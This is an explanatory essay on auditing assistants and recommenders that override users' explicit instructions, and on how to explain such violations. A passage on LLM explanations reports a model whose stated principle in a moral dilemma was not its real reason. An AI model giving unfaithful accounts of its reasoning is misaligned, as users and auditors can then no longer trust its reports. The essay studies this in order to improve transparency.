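By the time Alice complains, α has shrunk further, the learner has updated her weights and Bob's calendar has changed. The assistant therefore needs to save a snapshot of all three with every list it shows.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The stated preference as stored, with the user's own words and the date | Checking that the software recorded what she meant |
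| The model version and learned weights | Running the same ranking again |
| α | Seeing how much her statements counted |
| Whether the option was exploratory, and the probability of showing it | Separating experiments from best guesses |
| The constraints the system relaxed | Checking whether it had to break the rule |
| The weight of each objective, including the operator's | Testing whether another aim decided the result |
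| The options considered, with their feature values | Re-ranking them, and seeing what she had to choose from |

Published code can't replace these values. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts in X's feed back through about 615,000 lines of code from a 2025 release, which predates the code described earlier. At 13 points, the code that ran depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, one factor lowered the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Its default was 0.75, but the live system could override that, so an auditor couldn't tell how much the scores were lowered. Similarly, an auditor with only PTIME's formula couldn't tell whether α was 0.9 or 0.1 when Alice's list appeared.

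Full snapshots of a feed take a lot of storage. The 2025 version of X's feed gathered about 1,700 posts each time a user opened it. A smaller record could keep the items shown and the best few alternatives that complied with the user's instructions. Alice's snapshots also contain Bob's and Chris's availability, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete them after a set period.

### The tests, in order

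The auditor works through four questions:

1. Did the software record the preference as the user meant it?
2. Was the option exploratory?
3. Was any compliant option feasible?
4. Does the ranking reverse when the auditor sets α to 1, removes recent events or sets the operator's weight to zero?

The order matters because an early answer can make the later tests meaningless. If the software stored "no meetings before 10" as a mild liking for afternoons, setting α to 1 gives full weight to the wrong preference. If the assistant picked 9:00 at random, the ranking didn't cause that choice. If 9:00 was the only time all three people were free, changing the weights would not have produced a later meeting.

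The auditor checks the recording by comparing Alice's words with the stored version and trying that version on a few invented cases, such as a 9:30 meeting. This catches the software's mistakes, but it won't reveal that Alice misjudged what she wanted or has since changed her mind. The check is easier if the software stores her preferences in a form people can read. In *Using Qualitative Preferences to Guide Schedule Optimization*, Wells (2023) stored preferences as comparisons that hold other things equal, and built software that could explain which preferences separated one feasible schedule from another.

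For ε-greedy choice, the exploration flag shows whether exploration caused the recommendation. UCB and Thompson sampling have no separate exploratory step, so the auditor ranks the options again, leaving out the bonus for UCB or using each option's average instead of its random draw for Thompson sampling. If 9:00 no longer ranks first, exploration caused the recommendation.

The auditor can check feasibility with the solvers described in the previous section, but should run them on every available time, not just the options that reached the ranking stage. If 14:00 was free but candidate generation dropped it, the assistant could have followed the rule, and changing the ranking weights won't fix the problem. If a compliant option went to someone else, as Edith's desk did, the method of Pozanco and colleagues can identify which requests justified that assignment.

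Counterfactual re-ranking can answer the last question. It recomputes the list from the snapshot with one input changed and the rest held fixed. For the shopper, setting λ to zero puts the canvas shoes first, so the promotion kept them out of first place. Even if setting λ to zero leaves a list unchanged, the operator may still be responsible, because the predicted match may already reward engagement.

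### Replaying Alice's list

Suppose the software stored Alice's rule correctly, the 9:00 slot was not exploratory, and the afternoon slot was free. At the recorded α of 0.349, the 9:00 slot scored 0.591 and the afternoon slot 0.586. At α = 1, they score 0.2 and 0.86. The order reverses, so the learned weights put the 9:00 slot first.

The auditor can then trace those weights to Alice's past choices by leaving out a few choices at a time and fitting the weights again. This takes little computation in a system as small as PTIME. Suppose leaving out three particular choices changes W from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), where the first number is the weight on her morning rule and the second is the weight on early dates. At the same α, the 9:00 slot now scores 0.395 and the afternoon slot scores 0.723, so the afternoon slot ranks higher.

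The saved lists show which options Alice had on those three occasions. Every option started before 10:00 because her colleagues had no other slot free, and she took the earliest date each time. Her choices gave no evidence of whether she preferred mornings or afternoons. But they raised the weight on early dates, and because the two weights add up to 1, the weight on her morning rule fell. If the assistant had saved only the slots she picked, the log would show three meetings before 10:00, and her preference would seem to have changed.

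### When two causes act together

Alice's list reverses if the auditor either restores α to 1 or removes the three forced choices. Her faded instruction and the distorted weights were therefore both necessary to put 9:00 first. An auditor who stops at the first reversal will miss the other cause.

Either of two causes may also be enough on its own. Suppose a promotion and a shopper's browsing history would each have put the leather shoes first. Removing just one leaves the shoes first, so an auditor who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both. The auditor can avoid this by testing combinations. Three possible causes give 2³ = 8 versions of the ranking, which is manageable, but twenty give more than a million.

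How the causes combined affects what a user can do with an explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, notes that people are given reason codes as if they could act on one reason at a time. Changing one cause works if every cause was necessary, but not if either was enough on its own. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In the study, 23% of the explanations that gave people a valid way to change the decision were incomplete.

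### Dividing the result with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to causes, the method adds them one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the result changes as each is added, and averages the changes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of cause i, n is the number of causes, and v(S) is the result when only the causes in the group S are present. The sum covers every group that leaves out i. In Alice's case, v can be the 9:00 slot's lead over the afternoon slot:

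| Instruction has faded | Forced choices count | Lead of the 9:00 slot |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.660 |
| Yes | No | −0.328 |
| No | Yes | −0.660 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.004 |

If the fading comes first, it adds 0.332, and the forced choices then add another 0.332. If the forced choices come first, they add nothing because the learned weights don't count while α is 1. The fading then adds 0.664. Averaged over the two orders, the fading contributes 0.498, or three quarters of the total, and the choices contribute 0.166.

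These shares depend on what the auditor measures. If v is 1 when the 9:00 slot ranks first and 0 when it doesn't, each cause in Alice's case gets half. The promotion and the browsing history in the shopper's case would also get half each. But the engineer would have to remove both causes to fix the shopper's list and only one to fix Alice's, so the table of combinations is more useful than the shares for planning a repair.

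*Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling* (Mischek and Musliu, 2024) applied Shapley values to scheduling in an industrial test laboratory. Planners there set weights for objectives such as meeting internal due dates, using preferred employees and finishing projects quickly. Sometimes the software found a schedule that was optimal under those weights but not what the planners expected.

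The method takes the weights as given. For each combination of the five objectives, it sets the other weights to zero, picks the best schedule and records how well that schedule does on the objective the planner wants to improve. There are only 32 combinations, so it can calculate exactly how much each objective's weight helps or harms every objective, and it presents the results as a matrix. A planner might learn, for instance, that projects take so long because of the weight on keeping the number of jobs low.

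Mischek and Musliu tested whether this led to useful advice. Raising the weight of the target objective and lowering the weight of the objective that harmed it most improved the target in 39.4% of experiments, more often than any of the four other strategies. Two planners from the laboratory found the tool helpful, though they needed an explanation of its arrows, and the laboratory now uses an updated version for daily scheduling. The Shapley values explain the effects of a set of weights, but they can't show whether the weights match what the planners want.

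### Rankers with no separate weight for statements

The large neural ranker behind X's feed has no hand-engineered features and, like the sequence models described earlier, no α for an auditor to change. An auditor can still delete events from a user's history and rank the posts again. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a change in a post's score must come from the edited history. X has also published a small trained version that outsiders can run, but the full model may behave differently.

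Removing an event from the model's input doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, removed both by deleting the films that an explanation cited and retraining the recommender. They then checked whether the recommended film still came first. Retraining a large model for each complaint would take too much computation, and Yao and colleagues concede that even their faster approximation may take too much at scale.

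They also asked 400 people to rate explanations. Explanations that did well on the deletion test got higher ratings on average. But when people rated how well an explanation helped them understand the system, overlap in film genres predicted their ratings better than the deletion test did (a correlation of 0.46 against 0.37). Many wrote that a shared genre was easy to understand. An explanation can therefore seem transparent because it is familiar, whether or not it names the cause.

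Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared 11 methods for finding the past events behind a recommendation. They kept each trained model fixed, removed the events each method identified and checked whether the item dropped out of the top three or five. In one test on film ratings, the most effective method pushed the item out of the top three 81% of the time, but removed about 11 events to do so. Another method removed only one event and succeeded 18% of the time. For a recommender that uses the whole network of users and items, the most effective methods sometimes removed tens of thousands of interactions. In such cases, influence may be spread so widely that no short list of causes exists.

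### Reasons written by a language model

A chatbot can explain a suggestion by saying, "I suggested 9:00 because Chris is busy later". That reason may be true even if it played no part in the choice. A faithful explanation names what determined the output, and fluent writing is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which even nonfactual explanations could persuade users to accept recommendations.

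Some explanations can't be relied on to identify a cause because they make claims that the user's own words don't support. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, checked explanations from six systems against users' own product reviews. Depending on the system and product category, the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of the generated statements on average, although the texts scored 0.81 to 0.90 on a standard measure of similarity. Most of these systems were several years old, so newer ones may do better.

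*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes a system that uses explanations to improve its recommendations of places to visit. Removing a place from the user's history changed the system's prediction 1.71 times as much, on average, when the explanation mentioned that place as when it didn't. The explanations therefore tended to pick out history that affected the prediction, but an average can't show whether any particular explanation did.

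In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations, closing 30% of the gap would raise that to 86%. Each model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack.

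But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle could not have been the whole reason for the first choice, but the researchers could tell only by changing the case and asking again.

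An auditor can do the same with Alice's assistant by giving Chris a free afternoon and repeating the request. The auditor should use a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could otherwise bias the new one, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out. The auditor should also run the test several times, since a model may give different answers to the same request.

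The test also needs a control. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between options and say what a rejected one lacked. He added the missing fact to that option and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but the other two didn't confirm the effect. His clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when he attached it to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. If Alice's assistant switches to the afternoon after an edit to Chris's calendar, the auditor should check whether an irrelevant edit has the same effect. In Rastogi's study, about a third of the specific complaints were also false, because the option already contained the supposedly missing fact.

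The auditor should also test causes that the model didn't mention. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected what AI shopping agents chose. Shuffling Alice's options would show whether the assistant picked 9:00 partly because that option came first in the input.

Asking the model for a better explanation may not help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one way of prompting made explanations look more like human reasoning but made them less faithful. Larger models gave more faithful explanations.

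A designer can avoid relying on the model's own explanation by working out the cause first and using a language model only to put it into words. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender for hotels, films and businesses that works this way. It uses a form of Shapley values to calculate which of the user's needs and the item's features contributed most to a prediction, then passes them to a language model to write up. This works because the recommender is a separate model with named inputs. If a chatbot chooses Alice's meeting itself, there is no such list of contributions, so the auditor has to change the request and ask again.

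## Choosing whether to follow the instruction, ask, or adapt

Alice's 9:00 meeting came first because her instruction had faded and three forced choices had distorted her learned weights. An engineer can fix both faults, but Alice's recent choices will still sometimes conflict with something she told the assistant, and its designer has to decide what it should do then.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to store the instruction as a hard constraint. Alice then knows what will happen, and anyone can check whether the assistant complied. But the assistant will also enforce rules that are mistaken or out of date, and what people say can be a poor guide to what they want.

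Another policy treats the instruction as one signal among several. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, do this for requests in ordinary language:

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

This suits requests with no sharp boundary, such as films with a certain mood, and lets the system rely on behaviour for everything the user hasn't mentioned. But it also makes the request a soft constraint, even if the request is "Never recommend me war movies", an example from Carroll and colleagues, who mention filtering as an alternative.

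The designer also has to choose w. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender, calls this difficult. Readers who change their declared interests should notice a difference in their recommendations, but few of the usual accuracy measures test whether a recommender respects those interests.

The system can also let an instruction expire after a stated period, as Threads does with written requests. Unlike decay, expiry gives the user an end date, but it suits only temporary wishes.

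Finally, the assistant can ask Alice whether she still wants her mornings free. Her answer is more reliable than any model's prediction, and she can give a reason that her choices don't reveal. But questions take up her attention, and she uses an assistant partly to avoid making such decisions.

### A rule for asking

A designer can work out when a question is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Horvitz's twelve principles include asking the user to resolve important uncertainties,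 while considering how much a needless question would bother her.

The same reasoning applies to Alice's rule, using costs instead of values. Let p be the probability that she now prefers the learned option, the 9:00 slot. Suppose that following a stale instruction costs 2, departing from a valid one costs 8, and asking costs 0.5. The expected costs are:

- follow the instruction: 2p
- depart from it: 8(1 − p)
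- ask: 0.5

Following the instruction has a lower expected loss than asking when 2p < 0.5, which means p is below 0.25. Departing from it has a lower expected loss than asking when 8(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p is above 0.9375. Between these two values, the assistant should ask. If it cannot ask, it should depart only when p is above 0.8, the value at which following and departing both have an expected loss of 1.6.

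For any costs F (following a stale instruction), D (departing wrongly) and Q (asking), the assistant should ask when p lies between Q/F and 1 − Q/D. The bounds move with the situation:

| Situation | F | D | Q | Follow below | Depart above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes a time | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| It books the meeting and invites everyone | 2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
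| Alice can undo the choice with one tap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The 9:00 slot is the last chance to meet a client | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Alice is in the middle of other work | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

When departing from an instruction would be hard to undo, the assistant needs to be almost certain before it does so without asking. Following the instruction can also be hard to undo. For example, if the client leaves town on Tuesday, even a 5% chance that Alice would take the early slot justifies asking her.

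The designer sets the costs by judgement, and an operator that profits from departures has a reason to set D too low. LookOut let users set the costs themselves or the two thresholds directly.

Estimating p is harder. LookOut's first model learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, but an assistant has no similar set of examples of people dropping a rule. A careless estimate would also count Alice's three forced choices as evidence. An overconfident assistant that puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8 departs from the rule, with an expected loss of 1.6, when asking would have meant a loss of 0.5.

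### Why questions should be rare

Each question makes the next one more annoying, so Q rises as the assistant asks more often. When Q reaches 1.6, the two bounds meet at 0.8, and the assistant should never ask.

People who get too many questions may also stop reading them. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking now costs

0.5 + 0.1 × [2p + 8(1 − p)]

and the range in which it pays shrinks from 0.25–0.94 to 0.50–0.91.

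A good way to ask less often is to ask about the rule rather than each meeting. If the answer to "Do you still want to keep your mornings free?" settles the next ten proposals, the loss from asking is 0.05 per proposal, and the question is worth asking once p passes 0.025. In a feed, only questions about rules make sense. Suppose an unwanted or missing video matters a hundredth as much as a badly chosen meeting. A question can then prevent a loss of at most 0.016 per video, so it has to settle at least 32 videos to make up for the loss of 0.5 from asking.

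The form and timing of a question also affect how much it burdens the user. In research that Jugovac and Jannach review, people took longer to rate items on finer scales and rated fewer of them, which favours a plain yes or no. LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading her email before offering help, and withdrew a question if she ignored it. When it couldn't identify a particular time in the message, it opened the relevant week instead of guessing. Similarly, Alice's assistant could list the afternoon slots and add one line offering to look at earlier times.

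### What happens when users take control

The rule assumes that the user's answer improves the result. Experiments that compared user control with automatic adaptation give mixed support for this.

Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), gave 27 students three versions of a software menu, each with room for four items at the top. In the static version, the researchers chose the four items that the task used most. In the adaptive version, the software kept changing them to match what the student used often or recently. In the adaptable version, the places began empty and the student filled them. The students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, following a real sequence from an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word. They could customise the adaptable menu between the two rounds. These are the results for the second round:

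| Menu | Mean time, all 27 | Mean time, the 22 who customised properly | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 s | 302 s | 4 |
| Adaptive | 332 s | 327 s | 8 |
| Adaptable | 319 s | 301 s | 15 |

Students did as well with menus they customised as with the static menu, which the researchers had designed knowing the task in advance. But these times exclude the customising itself, which took 142 seconds on average. Customising saved 26 seconds per round over the adaptive menu, so a student would need more than five rounds to make up that time, and one round represented about four weeks of the office assistant's work. The speed gain is therefore a weaker argument for control than the fact that students clearly preferred having it.

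Giving users control can also make results worse. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of a news recommender that showed users their profiles as lists of keywords. Users could add or remove keywords, and the recommendations changed immediately. Ten graduate students collected articles for reports on school security and food contamination, with an editable profile for one topic and a hidden profile for the other. Of the articles they collected, 75% were relevant when they could edit the profile and 87% when it was hidden.

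The students who edited their profiles most tended to get the worst recommendations. One removed 15 keywords and got lists in which only 30% of the top 20 articles were relevant. Two students who worked on the same topic and changed nothing got 94% and 100%. Removing a keyword seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one, although that estimate comes from ten people. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky tested another news recommender with editable profiles and also advised caution.

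These results don't show that a recommender should overrule its users. The student who removed 15 keywords had poor recommendations from the start of the measured session, which may have prompted some of the edits. Other students may have removed words to get rid of articles they had already read. More importantly, the researchers assigned the topics and judged which articles were relevant. Someone who removes "school security" from her own feed can't be wrong about what she wants to read in the way a student could be wrong about what the researchers considered relevant. She may still misjudge how removing one keyword will change a ranking, so letting her state the result she wants is safer than having her edit the model's inputs.

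Live feedback may help people edit their profiles well. Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015), in *Hypothetical Recommendation*, asked 129 people to update old film profiles. Some saw new recommendations after every change, while others saw them only at the end. In the subgroup the researchers analysed, deleting a film reduced prediction error by more than 4% on average for people with live feedback, and didn't help the others. The researchers think people used the display to trace a bad recommendation to the film in their profile that caused it.

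With live feedback, people also rated the recommendations' accuracy 16% higher after their edits (p = 0.075), although actual accuracy had not changed across the whole group. This complicates studies that rely on users' own judgements. GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* summarises a 2015 study in which Harper and colleagues let users of the film site MovieLens adjust how popular their recommended films were. Users reported that the adjusted lists fitted their preferences better and were more helpful for finding films to watch. Some of that improvement could come from the pleasure of having made the changes. Still, most users wanted more popular films and a minority wanted more obscure ones, so no single setting would have suited everyone.

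Carroll and colleagues had 19 users of the film site Letterboxd look for recommendations for eight minutes with ordinary filters and eight minutes with both filters and written requests. With written requests, participants rated their control at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 with filters alone, and their satisfaction at 5.7, compared with 4.9. They marked 16% of the films as interesting, compared with 14%, but this difference was not significant. The study set the weight on the written request at 0.995, so it tested a system that followed the request almost entirely rather than one that balanced it against the user's behaviour.

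### Prompts during ordinary use

Unlike someone choosing films for eight minutes, someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't paying attention to the controls. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether prompts could make up for this. Compass is a YouTube Shorts browser extension in which users write preferences such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". It asks the user about a video when the match to a preference is uncertain, and shows only a small marker when the match is fairly certain. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding them. This is close to Horvitz's rule, since the extension interrupts mainly when the answer is in doubt.

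Fifteen people used either Compass or a version without prompts for ten days. In both versions, users could write and change preferences whenever they liked.

| Average | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score | 84.1 | 83.2 |

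An average of 0.14 means one refinement among seven people in ten days. People without prompts often forgot about the extension or lost track of what they had asked for. The prompts didn't make Compass feel noticeably harder to use.

The improvement in users' feeds is weaker evidence for asking them questions. Compass also steered YouTube automatically by simulating the behaviour of someone with the user's stated preferences, while people in the other group had to start the simulation themselves and rarely did. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to this difference. A simpler design might have achieved much of it by applying the stated preferences automatically, without asking anything.

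Questions can also help when someone first writes an instruction. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built some custom Bluesky feeds from people's own descriptions and others from interviews that probed for gaps and awkward cases. Participants significantly preferred the feeds built from interviews.

### Scope, strength and duration

Every instruction has a scope (what it covers), a strength (how firmly it applies) and a duration (how long it lasts), but users rarely state all three.

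| Instruction | Scope | Strength | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No meetings before 10" | All meetings, or perhaps not overseas calls | Never | Not stated |
| "No diet videos until June" | Recommendations, and perhaps search results | Never | Until 1 June |
| "Fewer disaster videos, but keep my local newspaper" | A subject, with one source exempt | Less often | Not stated |

The last example adapts one from Trattner, who separates the source of a news item from its subject and its style. Someone tired of disaster videos may still want her newspaper's report on a local flood. He also argues that changing the recommendations should not remove accounts she has chosen to follow or stop her from finding the coverage through search.

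A user may want an instruction to apply only on some occasions. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) repeatedly asked for separate feeds that they could switch on and off, and most preferred to define their own content tags. Alice might likewise want one rule for school terms and another for holidays.

People already expect different controls to have different strengths. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for building a Bluesky feed. Participants used broad controls to set the feed's direction, actions on individual posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. A recommender that turns all of these into small changes to one score loses the distinction users make between them. Participants also cared more about being able to check and repair the result than about having fewer controls.

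An instruction can last until a date, until an event or until the user changes it. If she gives no duration, the designer has to choose a default. If she says "no" or "never", the rule should probably stay until she changes it, while a request made during a football tournament probably needn't last beyond the final. The best time to settle such details is when she gives the instruction, because she is already thinking about it and answering one more question takes little effort. A full interview for every rule would be too much, but Alice's assistant could reasonably ask whether "no meetings before 10" includes calls with the Singapore office.

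### Trattner's proposal

Trattner proposed in November 2026 that an explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one article on a paused subject should not end the pause. The recommender may adapt only softer requests, such as "show less", to later behaviour. He treats showing a subject less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice as three different requests, and wants platforms to make the difference obvious where the user chooses between them.

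He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to know what will replace it. If a feed drops disaster videos, it might show more from followed accounts, chosen topics or whatever is popular, and some people would like one of these much less than another.

The rule for asking fits Trattner's distinction between removals and softer requests once D, the figure for a wrong departure, includes the loss of trust. With D at 8, the rule lets the assistant depart from an instruction when p is above 0.94, which seems to conflict with this proposal, but that figure counted only one badly chosen meeting. If the assistant breaks a rule that Alice stated outright, she can no longer rely on her other rules either, and may start checking every proposal. As D grows, the upper bound approaches 1, so the assistant can only follow or ask. For a soft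 request, D might be 1, and the assistant could then adapt once p passed 0.5.

If the system is firmly committed never to override an explicit removal on its own initiative, Alice also doesn't have to trust the operator's numbers. This matters because the operator estimates p, usually sets the costs, and may gain from departing from her instruction. The system can still ask her whether the rule should change if her behaviour suggests it.

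### Forgotten rules, overlapping topics and unused settings

People forget their settings, so a rule that lasts until further notice may stay in force after they stop wanting it. Setting a review date handles this better than letting rules decay, which also weakens the ones people still want. Suppose a rule like Alice's has a 2% chance of becoming stale each month. Without other evidence, the probability that it is stale passes 0.25 in the fifteenth month, so the assistant should ask about it roughly every 15 months. Relevant behaviour could justify asking sooner. If she ignores the question, the assistant should keep the rule, because a missed notification is very weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

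Overlapping topics are a more serious problem. The assistant can always tell whether a meeting starts before 10:00, but a feed needs a classifier to decide whether a video is about dieting, and a cooking video may be about both food and weight loss. If the feed would otherwise have shown a user 40 diet videos in a month and the classifier catches 95% of them, she will still see two. A stricter classifier might catch those two but also remove recipes she wanted. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and says the interface should show how the request was interpreted and let the user correct it. TikTok says its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely.

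A platform can therefore promise that an exclusion won't weaken over time, but it can promise complete removal only for things it can identify exactly, such as an account, a word or an hour of the day. Even if an occasional misclassified video gets through, this still answers the main complaint about "not interested" buttons, which is that the unwanted subject gradually becomes common again.

Most people will never use such controls. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely touch existing controls, which often don't work when people do use them. When MovieLens let people choose between recommendation algorithms, 25% tried the feature, and most of those switched only a few times before settling on one. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports more activity in a 53-day trial of a recommender with user controls, where participants changed their settings 248 times and used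 "don't recommend" at least 79 times. People who join such a trial are probably more interested in user controls than most.

People who rarely use a control may still be dissatisfied. It is sensible to stop pressing a button that has no visible effect, and people may also not see what a control is for. Of the five students who failed to customise Findlater and McGrenere's menu properly, four had used it before either of the other menus, so they had not yet seen the benefit of having the right items at the top. Barua and colleagues' prompts suggest that many more people will refine their preferences if they are offered the chance while using the feed.

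Explicit instructions also deserve more weight because they are rare. A feed may record thousands of views for each explicit removal, so ignoring a removal discards information the feed is unlikely to get again. But binding instructions don't help people who never give any, and Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for them. A recommender that has only a user's behaviour to work from will still have to guess which of her habits she would rather not encourage.

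## What to tell the user, and how to word it

Even a recommender that treats removals as binding will sometimes go against one, because a classifier misses a video or three colleagues share no free time after 10:00. The user will then want an explanation, and some of the best evidence on what she will want to know comes from CALO, the office assistant that contained PTIME. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton interviewed 14 people who had used CALO for up to two weeks for *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008).

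### What CALO's users asked for

The researchers grouped the answers from their 40-question interviews into eight themes, one of which was being ignored. Users told CALO what they wanted, and it did something else. This would annoy people in any software, but CALO's users expected it to learn from them, which could turn annoyance into a sense of betrayal. If an ordinary calendar let a colleague book Alice at 9:00, she would think it lacked a useful feature, but if an assistant proposed 9:00 after confirming her rule, she would feel more as if it had broken a promise.

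The four questions users most wanted to ask were what CALO was doing at that moment, why it had done something, when it would finish and what sources of information it had used. Sources mattered partly because a single error that looked like bad reasoning reduced trust more than an error users could trace to bad data. This reaction is sensible. If Bob's calendar wrongly shows him as busy all afternoon, he can correct it and Alice can carry on. But if the assistant had the right calendars and her rule and still put 9:00 first, she has reason to doubt its other suggestions too.

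The same team built an explainer for CALO called ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment). *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of CALO buying a laptop, which involves collecting three quotes, getting approval and sending the order to the purchasing department. If the user asks why CALO is collecting quotes, ICEE can answer that this is one step in buying the laptop. It then suggests follow-up questions, such as when the step will finish or what sources CALO used.

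ICEE based each answer on a stored justification that recorded which of the user's goals the task served, which conditions had allowed it to start, and whether any condition for ending it was still unmet. It could therefore handle all four of the questions users most wanted to ask. It was less well suited to Alice's question about why the assistant proposed something she had ruled out. In 2007, the team was still working on explanations of conflicts and failures.

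Glass and colleagues concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns users raised about trust. They couldn't confirm this from their interviews, because they asked people what would help and didn't compare CALO with and without explanations. Of those concerns, being ignored is the one an explanation alone is least likely to fix, because if Alice hears why her rule had no effect and the same thing happens next week, the assistant has still ignored her.

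### The parts of a good explanation

The interviews, together with the causes described earlier, suggest five things that an explanation of a violation should do:

1. acknowledge the instruction
2. name the cause
3. state what the user gave up
4. state whether the instruction still applies
5. offer a way to correct the problem

Acknowledging the user's instruction addresses her complaint about being ignored. Repeating it in her own words works best, because she can see at once if the software recorded something else. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021), a survey of music recommenders, describes research suggesting that what listeners don't want to hear could be as informative as what they like, though designers often build explanations only from likes.

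The explanation should give the cause identified by the attribution tests described earlier. If two causes acted together, as Alice's faded rule and forced choices did, it should give both. "You recently chose early dates" would be true, but it would leave out that she had no later options and make the result sound like her own doing. If the operator can't establish the cause, as may happen with a large neural ranker, it should say so rather than offer a plausible guess.

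If an explanation states what the user gave up, she can act on it. For example, telling Alice "Thursday at 14:00 would keep your rule" lets her choose the later date. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) cites an experiment with an online shop in which explaining trade-offs made the recommender seem more honest.

The fourth part is easy to get wrong. With PTIME's decaying α, Alice's rule loses influence over time even if she never deletes it. An assistant might reassure her that the rule is "still on", but it should tell her about the decay and let her stop it.

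The way a user can correct a recommendation should fit what caused it. If a promotion put the leather shoes first, a button for deleting past choices doesn't help. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012), in *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models*, propose a two-way design in which the system explains a preference by the criteria behind it and the user can reply with her own explanation, which updates the model. Alice could reply that she took the early meetings only because nothing else was free, which she couldn't convey with a single button marked "wrong".

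How fully an explanation should cover the five parts depends partly on what the user risks by accepting the recommendation. *Paper Session 1*, from the programme of the 2018 RecSys conference on recommenders, summarises a study of dating recommendations with 287 participants. When accepting a recommendation had a significant downside, such as expense or emotional risk, people responded better to explanations that covered both sides' preferences than to ones that covered only their own. When there was almost no downside, the longer explanations did worse. By analogy, Alice may want to know why 9:00 suits Bob and Chris before she gives up a morning, but someone deciding whether to skip a video needs only a few words.

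### Good and bad wordings for each cause

The table uses the earlier examples of Alice's meetings, the diet videos and the leather shoes. In the second row, the user asked only for fewer diet videos. If the user had firmly excluded them, they should be kept out of any experiment.

| Cause | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recent behaviour outweighed the rule | "Suggested for you, based on your preferences." | "This is at 9:00, although you asked for no meetings before 10:00. You have recently chosen the earliest dates, and those choices now outweigh your rule. Thursday at 14:00 would keep the rule but is two days later. Your rule will go on losing weight unless you make it permanent. Make it permanent?" |
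| Exploration | "Something new we think you'll love!" | "You asked for fewer diet videos. This one is a test of whether that has changed, and it took the place of a video you would probably have liked more. Your request still applies, and skipping this won't weaken it. Stop tests on this topic?" |
| The software recorded the rule wrongly | "You prefer afternoons, but this time scored higher." | "You wrote 'no meetings before 10', but the assistant saved this as 'prefers afternoons', so it put 9:00 ahead of a free slot at 14:00. The rule now reads 'never before 10:00'. Is that right?" |
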